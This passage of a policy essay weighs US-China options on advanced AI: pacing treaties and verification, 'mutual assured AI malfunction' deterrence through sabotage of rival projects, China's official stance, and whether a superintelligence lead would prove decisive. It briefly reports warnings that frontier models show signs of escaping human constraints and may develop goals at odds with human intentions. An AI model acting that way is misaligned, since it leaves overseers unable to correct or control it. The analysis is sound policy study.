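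Many of IFP's 23 recommendations would be useful under either policy. IFP wants a government and industry consortium to develop verification technology, and American officials to use their dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement. It also recommends tighter chip controls, which would give the United States more time but might make China less willing to talk.

### What nuclear arms control suggests

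START is a good example of rivals limiting weapons they both valued. It capped each side at 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and required each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The two sides also shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, information they would once have considered far too secret.

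START's inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. They checked missiles and bombers, while AI inspectors would have to enforce the draft's limit of 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. Governments owned all the weapons START covered, but private companies own most AI chips. START also didn't require anyone to stop researching better missiles.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows how such a deal can end. It restricted missile defences so that neither side could hope to attack first and block the retaliation. Like the NPT, it let a country withdraw if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, because he wanted defences against missiles from smaller hostile states, and the United States left in June 2002 without breaking the treaty's rules. A country could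 leave an AI agreement in the same way once it thought a breakthrough was worth more than the other side's restraint, and a rival that expected this would start preparing early.

The terms of a deal also affect whether countries will sign it. Hatz describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If the United States offered to pace AI while keeping its lead, Beijing could see the offer much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

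At least some people in Beijing draw an even gloomier lesson from American and Soviet nuclear coordination. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation there in which mentioning it drew this reply from a counterpart: "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark does not show what the government thinks, but American negotiators should probably use a different example.

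### What might bring China to agree

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual one and be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI if it refuses. The obvious way to do that is to restrict trade in what China's AI needs most, advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

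A threat that Washington would drop in return for pacing gives Beijing a reason to sign, unlike the export controls that Amodei wants to keep in any case. But the threat has to be large enough to matter, and the United States already restricts the best chips, so it has less left to threaten. China could also respond with limits on rare earths, as it did before the H20 deal of 2025.

The form of the limit also affects how much of its lead the United States would keep. If both countries slowed to half speed, the United States would stay ahead indefinitely. Under a fixed ceiling such as Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴, both could train new models of the same size, and the American advantage would consist mainly of the stronger models it had already built. A ceiling is therefore closer to the equal deal that Goldstein and Salib think China would need, but it is harder to get Washington to accept.

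### Cheating, lost benefits and concentrated power

The most serious technical objection is that better algorithms will make any limit on chips ineffective. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think it may be more practical to share safety research, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research needs no treaty, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. But it doesn't slow any developer down, and safety methods help only developers who take the time to apply them.

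Scher and colleagues' answer is the research ban, which would be harder to enforce now than when they proposed it. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously do enough AI research to matter, so companies could safely keep running them. A year later, Amodei reported that AI did much of the work of building its successors. A company could now break the ban by using a permitted model on permitted chips to do the banned research. Inspectors would have to check what models were being used for as well as whether anyone was training new ones, and Scher and colleagues warned that checking use would be more invasive.

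A halt would also mean more deaths and less wealth if stronger AI would have found new cures or made economies grow faster. The draft's exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars reduce these losses, but they favour specialised systems, and a new general-purpose model that was good at biology would still be over the limit. Even decades of delay may be worth it to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, but someone who puts it at 0.1% would reasonably prefer IFP's conditional approach, which restricts nothing until the danger is clearer. That approach depends on recognising the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

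Finally, an agreement strong enough to stop superintelligence would give a few officials a lot of power. They could decide which subjects scientists may study, track researchers' movements and deny chips to whole countries. A government could abuse those powers against its critics, or use safety as an excuse to hold back a foreign competitor. These risks would remain even though a race could concentrate power too. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes a review conference every three years and rules to protect secrets. Other countries could attend the conference and suggest amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them. The Council could also admit new members if the United States and China both agreed to share their control.

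## The case for deterring a rival by threatening its AI projects

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let its members bomb a data centre as a last resort. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

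The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

### How the threat would work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) starts from the fear that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, which would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system. In either case, Russia would see sabotaging the American project as self-defence.

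They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. They think this is the most likely way for a lead of a few months to turn into dominance, and a likely way for people to lose control.

A worried state would escalate in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step was enough, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To make mistakes less likely, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss what would provoke them, accept some inspection, and build data centres far from cities.

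MAIM is the first part of a three-part strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third is competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the American economy and armed forces.

These policies are in tension because nonproliferation requires tight security around trained models, while MAIM works only if rival governments can observe and disrupt a project. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a supporter of MAIM might choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Security that kept out terrorists but not Chinese intelligence might satisfy both policies, but it would leave American models open to the theft that Aschenbrenner most wants to prevent.

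### What deterrence needs

The threat can deter a rival only if the rival's project is visible and both sides recognise the point at which the project becomes intolerable. The threatening state must also be able to do lasting damage, and the rival must believe that it would do so.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threatening AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them often isn't |
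| Threshold | A nuclear attack | A stage in the gradual automation of research |
| Lasting damage | Surviving weapons can devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project |
| Belief | The victim has already suffered an attack | The saboteur has to attack first |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two differ. They add that MAIM, unlike MAD, only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

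A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show what the threat must achieve. A state considering a nuclear first strike gains *V* if the strike succeeds, which happens with probability π. It loses *D* if the strike fails, and pays *I* either way. It breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, or

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is worth making for any prize above about 12, but one that is 10% likely to succeed is worth making only for a prize above 910. A rival therefore deters a strike if its weapons would survive it. The paper argues that an AI race has no equivalent, because a state that came second could not retaliate against a winner that dominated every domain, so any threat has to take effect before the winner finishes.

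The same formula can describe a state deciding whether to race despite MAIM. Here π is the chance that its project survives sabotage, *I* is what the project costs, and *D* is any further punishment. If its rivals attack only the project, *D* is zero and the state breaks even when the prize is worth *I*/π. With a 10% chance of success, racing is worthwhile if the prize exceeds ten times the project's cost, so a government that expects success to bring world dominance would race.

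In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) similarly object that a state that gives in loses its programme, and would lose little more if it were attacked. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which would make *D* large but war more likely.

### Seeing the project and agreeing on the threshold

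Chips and data centres are the easiest things for a spy or a satellite to count, but they are an unreliable guide to progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, uses DeepSeek as its example. Better algorithms helped the company build its R1 model with much less hardware than American companies used, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. A government could miss a breakthrough like that. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

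Either mistake could be disastrous, and fear of making one pushes states to act quickly. If each side expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success, each has a reason to attack first. Spying doesn't solve this, because the methods used to find out how far a project has got can also be used to steal it. A state that expects sabotage will also try to hide its progress, perhaps with disinformation.

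Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing to superintelligence creates these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that frightened governments would spy on each other and consider attacks anyway. But a doctrine that makes sabotage a normal response gives governments another reason to hide their AI projects, which makes the visibility problem worse.

The threshold is just as contentious. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which the United States automates its research a little at a time and never gives China an obvious moment to object. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs doing research without people would be obvious enough, and that a vague threat can still deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring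 a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unknown, but nobody has tested it by taking down the power grid.

The reply is less convincing now than when it was made. Amodei says AI already does much of the work of building its successors, so American companies are approaching the proposed threshold gradually, as part of their ordinary business plans.

The threshold might also come too late for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave enough time, but some of their critics think it could take days or weeks. MIRI would prefer an earlier threshold, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor that more easily, but enforcing it would also delay useful AI.

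### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is very vulnerable now. Training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company needs to stay competitive.

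Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the vulnerability would last, because developers could rebuild, spread training over many sites or move into hardened facilities. MIRI points out that a developer can restart a disrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but did not halt it. Two games are a tiny sample, but the results fit the technical argument.

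Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They prefer it to a race, but expect it to slow AI rather than stop it for good. If projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable.

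Defenders of MAIM say delay is valuable in itself. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival forced to protect its data centres has less to spend on research, and that it reveals hostile intentions if it protects them while refusing to negotiate.

That last inference is risky. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict, and Mazarr suggests dispersing and hardening it. China could not easily tell whether a better-protected data centre was part of a bid for dominance or of a plan to survive an attack, so protecting data centres creates the same security dilemma as Germany's fleet did.

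### Whether the rival would believe the threat

To carry out the threat, a state would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival's homeland over something that most people regard as ordinary business. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid weakens their case, because if a vague American threat protects the grid, it may protect data centres too. Hatz describes an earlier proposal in which states would deter attacks on essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate, so that rival AI powers could coexist.

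Secret sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it is also a less clear warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of losing a project deters a state whether or not it could identify the attacker. But a government that can't identify its attacker doesn't know whom to negotiate with. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without realising that a cyberattack had already weakened it.

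In December 2025 Delaney estimated how likely MAIM was to happen, with China as the state making the threat. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did that, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives an overall chance of about 25%.

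These estimates are guesses, but the reasons behind them are useful. Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and China may prefer to copy American models rather than attack them. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China's willingness to attack also depends on whether it expects the United States to give way, so misjudging American resolve would distort two of the three estimates. Russia might have a stronger motive to attack than China because it has little hope of competing in AI, and a bargain between Washington and Beijing would not remove that motive.

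### A route to agreement or a substitute for one

In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja call it "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because a government that would refuse to halt voluntarily might accept inspections if the alternative were sabotage. As Delaney describes the hoped-for result, the United States and China would advance slowly and safely together, each still able to disable the other's projects.

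In the earlier worked example, if the threat of sabotage cut a lone racer's chance of winning from 90% to 70%, a government would need to fear catastrophe far less before it chose to pause regardless of what its rival did. But the example leaves out the harm from a war that sabotage might start, which could easily outweigh this benefit.

MIRI considers this approach circular. A state is supposed to get its rival to accept inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't make a precise threat against a project it can't yet see. It could threaten something else the rival values, though MIRI likens this to blackmail and says the rival would have reason to resist. The problem is easier to solve if inspections begin before either side feels desperate, but that requires some of the cooperation that MAIM is meant to produce.

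A threat is also more likely to lead to a deal if the state making it offers to limit itself. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

Mazarr would start with reassurance instead. The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies to withstand attacks and accidents. This plan suits the gradual, uneven arrival of superintelligence that Mazarr expects, but it would protect much less against a sudden leap. Neither this plan nor Frelinger and Mueller's strategy tries to slow AI, so neither would give safety researchers the extra time that a successful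 MAIM regime might.

### Whether any government has adopted it

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay presenting MAIM, called on the United States to clarify its position on destabilising rival projects. The CAIS Action Fund, linked to Hendrycks's centre, urged policymakers in a statement to "put this strategy into action". Neither is evidence that any government has adopted the strategy.

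In early 2026 Mazarr wrote that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts reportedly saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. This is the reading of one analyst, who opposes MAIM, but it casts doubt on the prediction by Hendrycks and his co-authors that MAIM will become the default.

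Governments could be preparing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands normally spy on rivals' technology and plan ways to disrupt it. A secret plan might help a state sabotage a project, but it would not deter a rival that did not know about it.

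## China's stated position, and whether it is racing

Supporters of American dominance assume that China will race whatever the United States does, while supporters of a deal think the United States could persuade China to stop. Many people in the AI industry hold firm views on this but know little about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes hearing them say they are not experts on China and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do.

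### The official case

Xi Jinping gave his fullest account of AI on 17 July 2026, when he spoke in person for the first time at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) provides an English text with notes. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Xi calls AI a product of humanity's collective wisdom and says China is committed to providing AI-related "international public goods". Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up cooperation centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use its weather-warning system. He also encourages companies to publish their models.

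He presents access to AI as a matter of equal rights, and warns that a growing divide between countries could create a "new historical injustice". Sheehan connects this phrase to China's account of its own past, in which it missed the industrial revolution and stronger powers took advantage. An essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, makes the same case, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries account for 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

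Xi wants countries to agree on a global framework by consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which it describes as supporting the UN. Xi opposes "placing one country's security over that of others", which Sheehan reads as a dig at the United States. The *Qiushi* essay more bluntly blames unilateral export controls and club-like groups of countries for destroying the trust that major powers would need to cooperate on military AI.

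This position serves China's interests, much as Amodei's serves Anthropic's. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that free Chinese models offer Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political preferences. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model and rely less on Chinese ones, for example. The promised aid may also be small, since 5,000 places over five years is only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. Still, most countries have no frontier AI company and have good reason to consider an offer of access.

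### Beijing's reply to Amodei

Two Chinese ministries criticised American policy in September 2026, and some reports have confused their statements. On 9 September the commerce ministry answered American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, and accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, but also offered talks between equals.

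Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. On 14 September, the foreign ministry rejected his call for continued chip restrictions (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), the commerce ministry also called the essay more proof that America wanted technological hegemony. But those words closely match the statement of 9 September, so the ministry was probably talking about distillation.

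Stan also describes the objections of three Chinese researchers quoted in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's eventual cooperation while restricting its access to chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people believe AI will determine the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

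Xiang's objection matters most to negotiators because it concerns the terms of Amodei's offer. Goldstein and Salib similarly argued that China would never accept a deal that kept it in second place. The commerce ministry's statement leaves open whether Beijing would join a slowdown that treated both countries equally.

### Adoption as the national aim

China's main AI policy of recent years is called AI Plus, as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every new development by whether it brings AGI closer. Xi gave his speech in the first year of the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's economic programme for 2026 to 2030, and the achievements he lists alongside the plan are economic. He says that the core industries of the "smart economy" are worth at least 1 trillion yuan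 and that smart devices have improved life in countless homes. He never mentions AGI or superintelligence in the speech.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and find little in China's public statements or actions to suggest it is trying to get there first. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, adds that Chinese AI companies compete with one another for survival. He says that even the Chinese government had little idea what DeepSeek had achieved until it became famous in January 2025. A government directing a race would presumably have known about one of its best teams.

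Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt in which America pursues superintelligence, the stag, while China collects hares by using AI in factories and hospitals. He warns that America could end up with nothing. The comparison describes the two countries' priorities well, but catching a stag takes at least two hunters, whereas one country might be able to build superintelligence alone.

China can want AI in every factory and also want to dominate. *China's AI Strategy* contrasts China's practical approach with American speculation about AGI, but also presents free Chinese models as a way to draw foreign developers and poorer countries into China's orbit. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar, likens this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi stressed both practical applications and superiority, according to CSET's *At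 the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. AI Plus is therefore weak evidence that China doesn't want to win, though it is good evidence that China doesn't plan to do so mainly through superintelligence.

The difference affects whether a deal is possible. A government that treats AI as one important technology among several probably expects the winner of a race to gain less, which would make a joint pause easier to sustain. But Chinese leaders who doubted that superintelligence was coming would also see little danger in it, so they would have less reason to accept limits.

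### What the companies say they want

China's leading AI companies are more ambitious than the official plans. In a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made clear he was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a September 2025 conference speech, calling superintelligence the ultimate aim.

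Some companies are also interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, though it was a chief executive's speech rather than a research plan.

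Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who describes himself as an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies believe in AGI and self-improvement more than most observers realise. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans. If so, an American slowdown would give them less to copy.

Chinese researchers may also mean something different by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that they tend to expect it to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden leap in software. She notes that each view suits its country's resources, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips. This difference could lead each government to overlook what the other is building.

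Chinese writers also describe AI development as a race. In September 2026 the commentator Zhou Li described an escalating "model race" and celebrated the narrowing gap with the United States. Chinese companies are clearly competing at the frontier, even if the state has not organised them for a race to superintelligence.

### Chips and the armed forces

China's treatment of foreign chips is some of the best evidence about its priorities, because it has meant giving something up. After the July 2025 deal reopened sales of Nvidia's H20, China refused to buy it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese officials also shunned the better H200 when Washington later allowed its sale. Graylin reports that companies needed Beijing's approval to buy the H200, and that 2026 remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested none had yet been sold.

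Beijing would probably have bought every H200 it could if it expected the first superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years. It seems to have cared more about securing customers for its own chipmakers and depending less on Washington. Other possible reasons for refusing the chips are fear of American tampering and confidence that Chinese companies could get enough chips by other routes. Those companies do want American chips, since some reportedly train their main models on them in Southeast Asia. The refusal also suggests that American negotiators should not count on chips as a bargaining tool, despite the H20 deal.

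There is much less public evidence about the armed forces. In 2025 The Cairo Review described all the companies building China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. This is only slightly reassuring, because an army can download an open-weight model without asking the company that made it. American approval of a model for the most sensitive military uses can take over a year, according to Graylin, who believes Chinese agencies move faster. China could therefore gain a military advantage by adopting models well, even without leading at the frontier. Evidence of military use alone would not show that it was racing to superintelligence.

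### Warnings about losing control

Chinese leaders spoke more often about the dangers of AI during 2026. On 8 July Xi called it an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", and Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) says his tone moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". In Shanghai nine days later, he called for efforts to constantly improve measures to prevent "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. A new version of China's AI safety framework, published in September, also names loss of control as a risk, according to an interview by 张 (2026) in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*.

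On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

The *Qiushi* essay followed on 16 November, under the name Qing Yuan. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning word for word on 27 November.

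Jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The warning is also a single sentence at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons.

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. They include safety red lines, better tools for detecting risks and room for industry to experiment. Countries would start with uncontroversial projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there. None of this would require anyone to slow down. If Qing Yuan believes that AI could soon end humanity, these proposals are far too small, but they make sense as a first step for governments that distrust one another.

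### What official texts can show

Outsiders can easily misread Chinese documents, and the word "control" is a good example. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s, "controllable" AI meant roughly that the state could control the technology it depended on. By the early 2020s, some documents used the term to mean human control over AI, and officials now also use it to mean control in industry. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content and less with data security and tampering.

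Much official concern is about the Party's own power. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, says China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. A new Chinese law could address that fear without addressing superintelligence.

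Even so, texts like these are useful evidence of what people in the system can safely say. Sheehan notes that officials and researchers will quote Xi's words to win regulatory fights and grants, so a Chinese scientist seeking money to study loss of control is in a stronger position than before. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cautions that advisers and scientists, not just Xi, help to shape policy.

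The texts can't show what leaders privately believe, or what they would give up to reduce the danger. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese leaders treated the safety of frontier models as a distant problem while their own models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, leaders may be more worried, or they may want to reassure foreign customers. They would give the same speeches for either reason. A rule that delayed a leading Chinese model because of its capabilities would be much stronger evidence of worry, since a Chinese company would lose money and China would lose some of its position.

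### How far China responds to American moves

China often responds directly on trade. By May 2025 it had answered American technology controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Cairo Review. The commerce ministry's threat over distillation fits the same pattern.

It is harder to say how much American policy has shaped China's longer-term aims. Kulacki describes a cycle, dating from the sanctions after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, in which the United States restricts technology and China makes progress anyway. He admits that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions. The wish for independence predates the chip controls of October 2022, since officials were already using "controllable" in that sense in the 2010s, but the controls probably made self-sufficiency more urgent.

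China has responded less to American concessions. For example, it refused the H20 and H200 chips. It may have doubted that the concessions would last, and a country that has lost access once will want its own supply whatever the current American president offers.

American talk of an AI race could still draw China into one, as Rendall and colleagues warn, and Chinese officials have almost certainly heard it. Sheehan thinks the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, although he doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive advantage. American speeches about permanent dominance make it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue that there would be no such advantage.

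### What would settle the question

The most useful observations are those that would be much more or much less likely if China were a follower seeking wide adoption of AI than if it were seeking dominance through superintelligence.

| What to watch | Follower seeking adoption | State seeking dominance through superintelligence | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Spread among companies and everyday uses | Pooled for a few huge training runs | Companies still compete for it |
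| Foreign chips | Willing to wait for Chinese ones | Buys all it can | Officials shunned the H200, but companies use American chips abroad |
| The best models | Companies publish them | The state keeps them secret | Many companies publish, though Beijing may restrict access |
| Response to an American slowdown | Progress slows too | Keeps its pace or speeds up | No long slowdown has happened |

Some of these signs would be ambiguous. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the cause might be a secret state project, but Schaefer gives two more ordinary reasons. Frontier models are expensive to train, so companies need to earn more from them, and the strongest ones may be too dangerous to release. Pooled computing power would be a clearer sign. China has much less compute than the United States, so the state might have to take chips from its own companies to match the largest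 American training runs, and those companies' customers would probably notice.

China's response to an American slowdown would be the best evidence of whether China is racing, but the United States would have to slow down first. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to test this and involves only one company. A slowdown of several months by all the leading American companies would be a better test, but it could use up much of the American lead.

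## Would the first country to build superintelligence keep its advantage?

Supporters of American dominance expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist that country or ever catch up. Amodei's limit on slowing down and the MAIM threat both depend on a version of this belief. It also determines the value of *W*, the winner's advantage, in the models of racing. If a lead would soon fade, a government would risk less by pausing, and its rival would have less reason to attack.

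### How a lead of months could become decisive

The best argument for a lasting advantage is that AI will speed up AI research. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems could improve the algorithms behind their successors and help design and manufacture better chips. Developers can copy a finished system, so a company that built one AI researcher as good as its best staff could soon run as many copies as its chips allowed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

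Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when AI takes over its research, and its pace then triples. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made 21 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the follower's pace also triples, it stays seven months behind, but each of those months now represents three times as much progress. If its pace only doubles, because it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on, it needs ten and a half months to make the same progress, and it keeps falling further behind. With a tenfold speed-up, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old pace.

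The leader would still have to use its advantage before rivals caught up. Cyberattacks would probably come first, since they need no new factories. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. Rendall and colleagues mention fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the superpowers had years to work out the rules of nuclear deterrence, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

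### More than one race

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the race has no single finish line. He divides it into four contests: building the best models, controlling compute, spreading technology and standards abroad, and putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A country that leads in one will not necessarily lead in the others. He thinks American companies will most likely sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models and apply AI to machines. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations.

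Military adoption may be the slowest of these races. Graylin cites reports that American planners prepared recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about 20 months old. If the armed forces take that long to adopt a model, a seven-month lead in building models gives them little advantage. A government that expected a decisive advantage would presumably adopt models faster, but it would then be relying on barely tested software for its defence.

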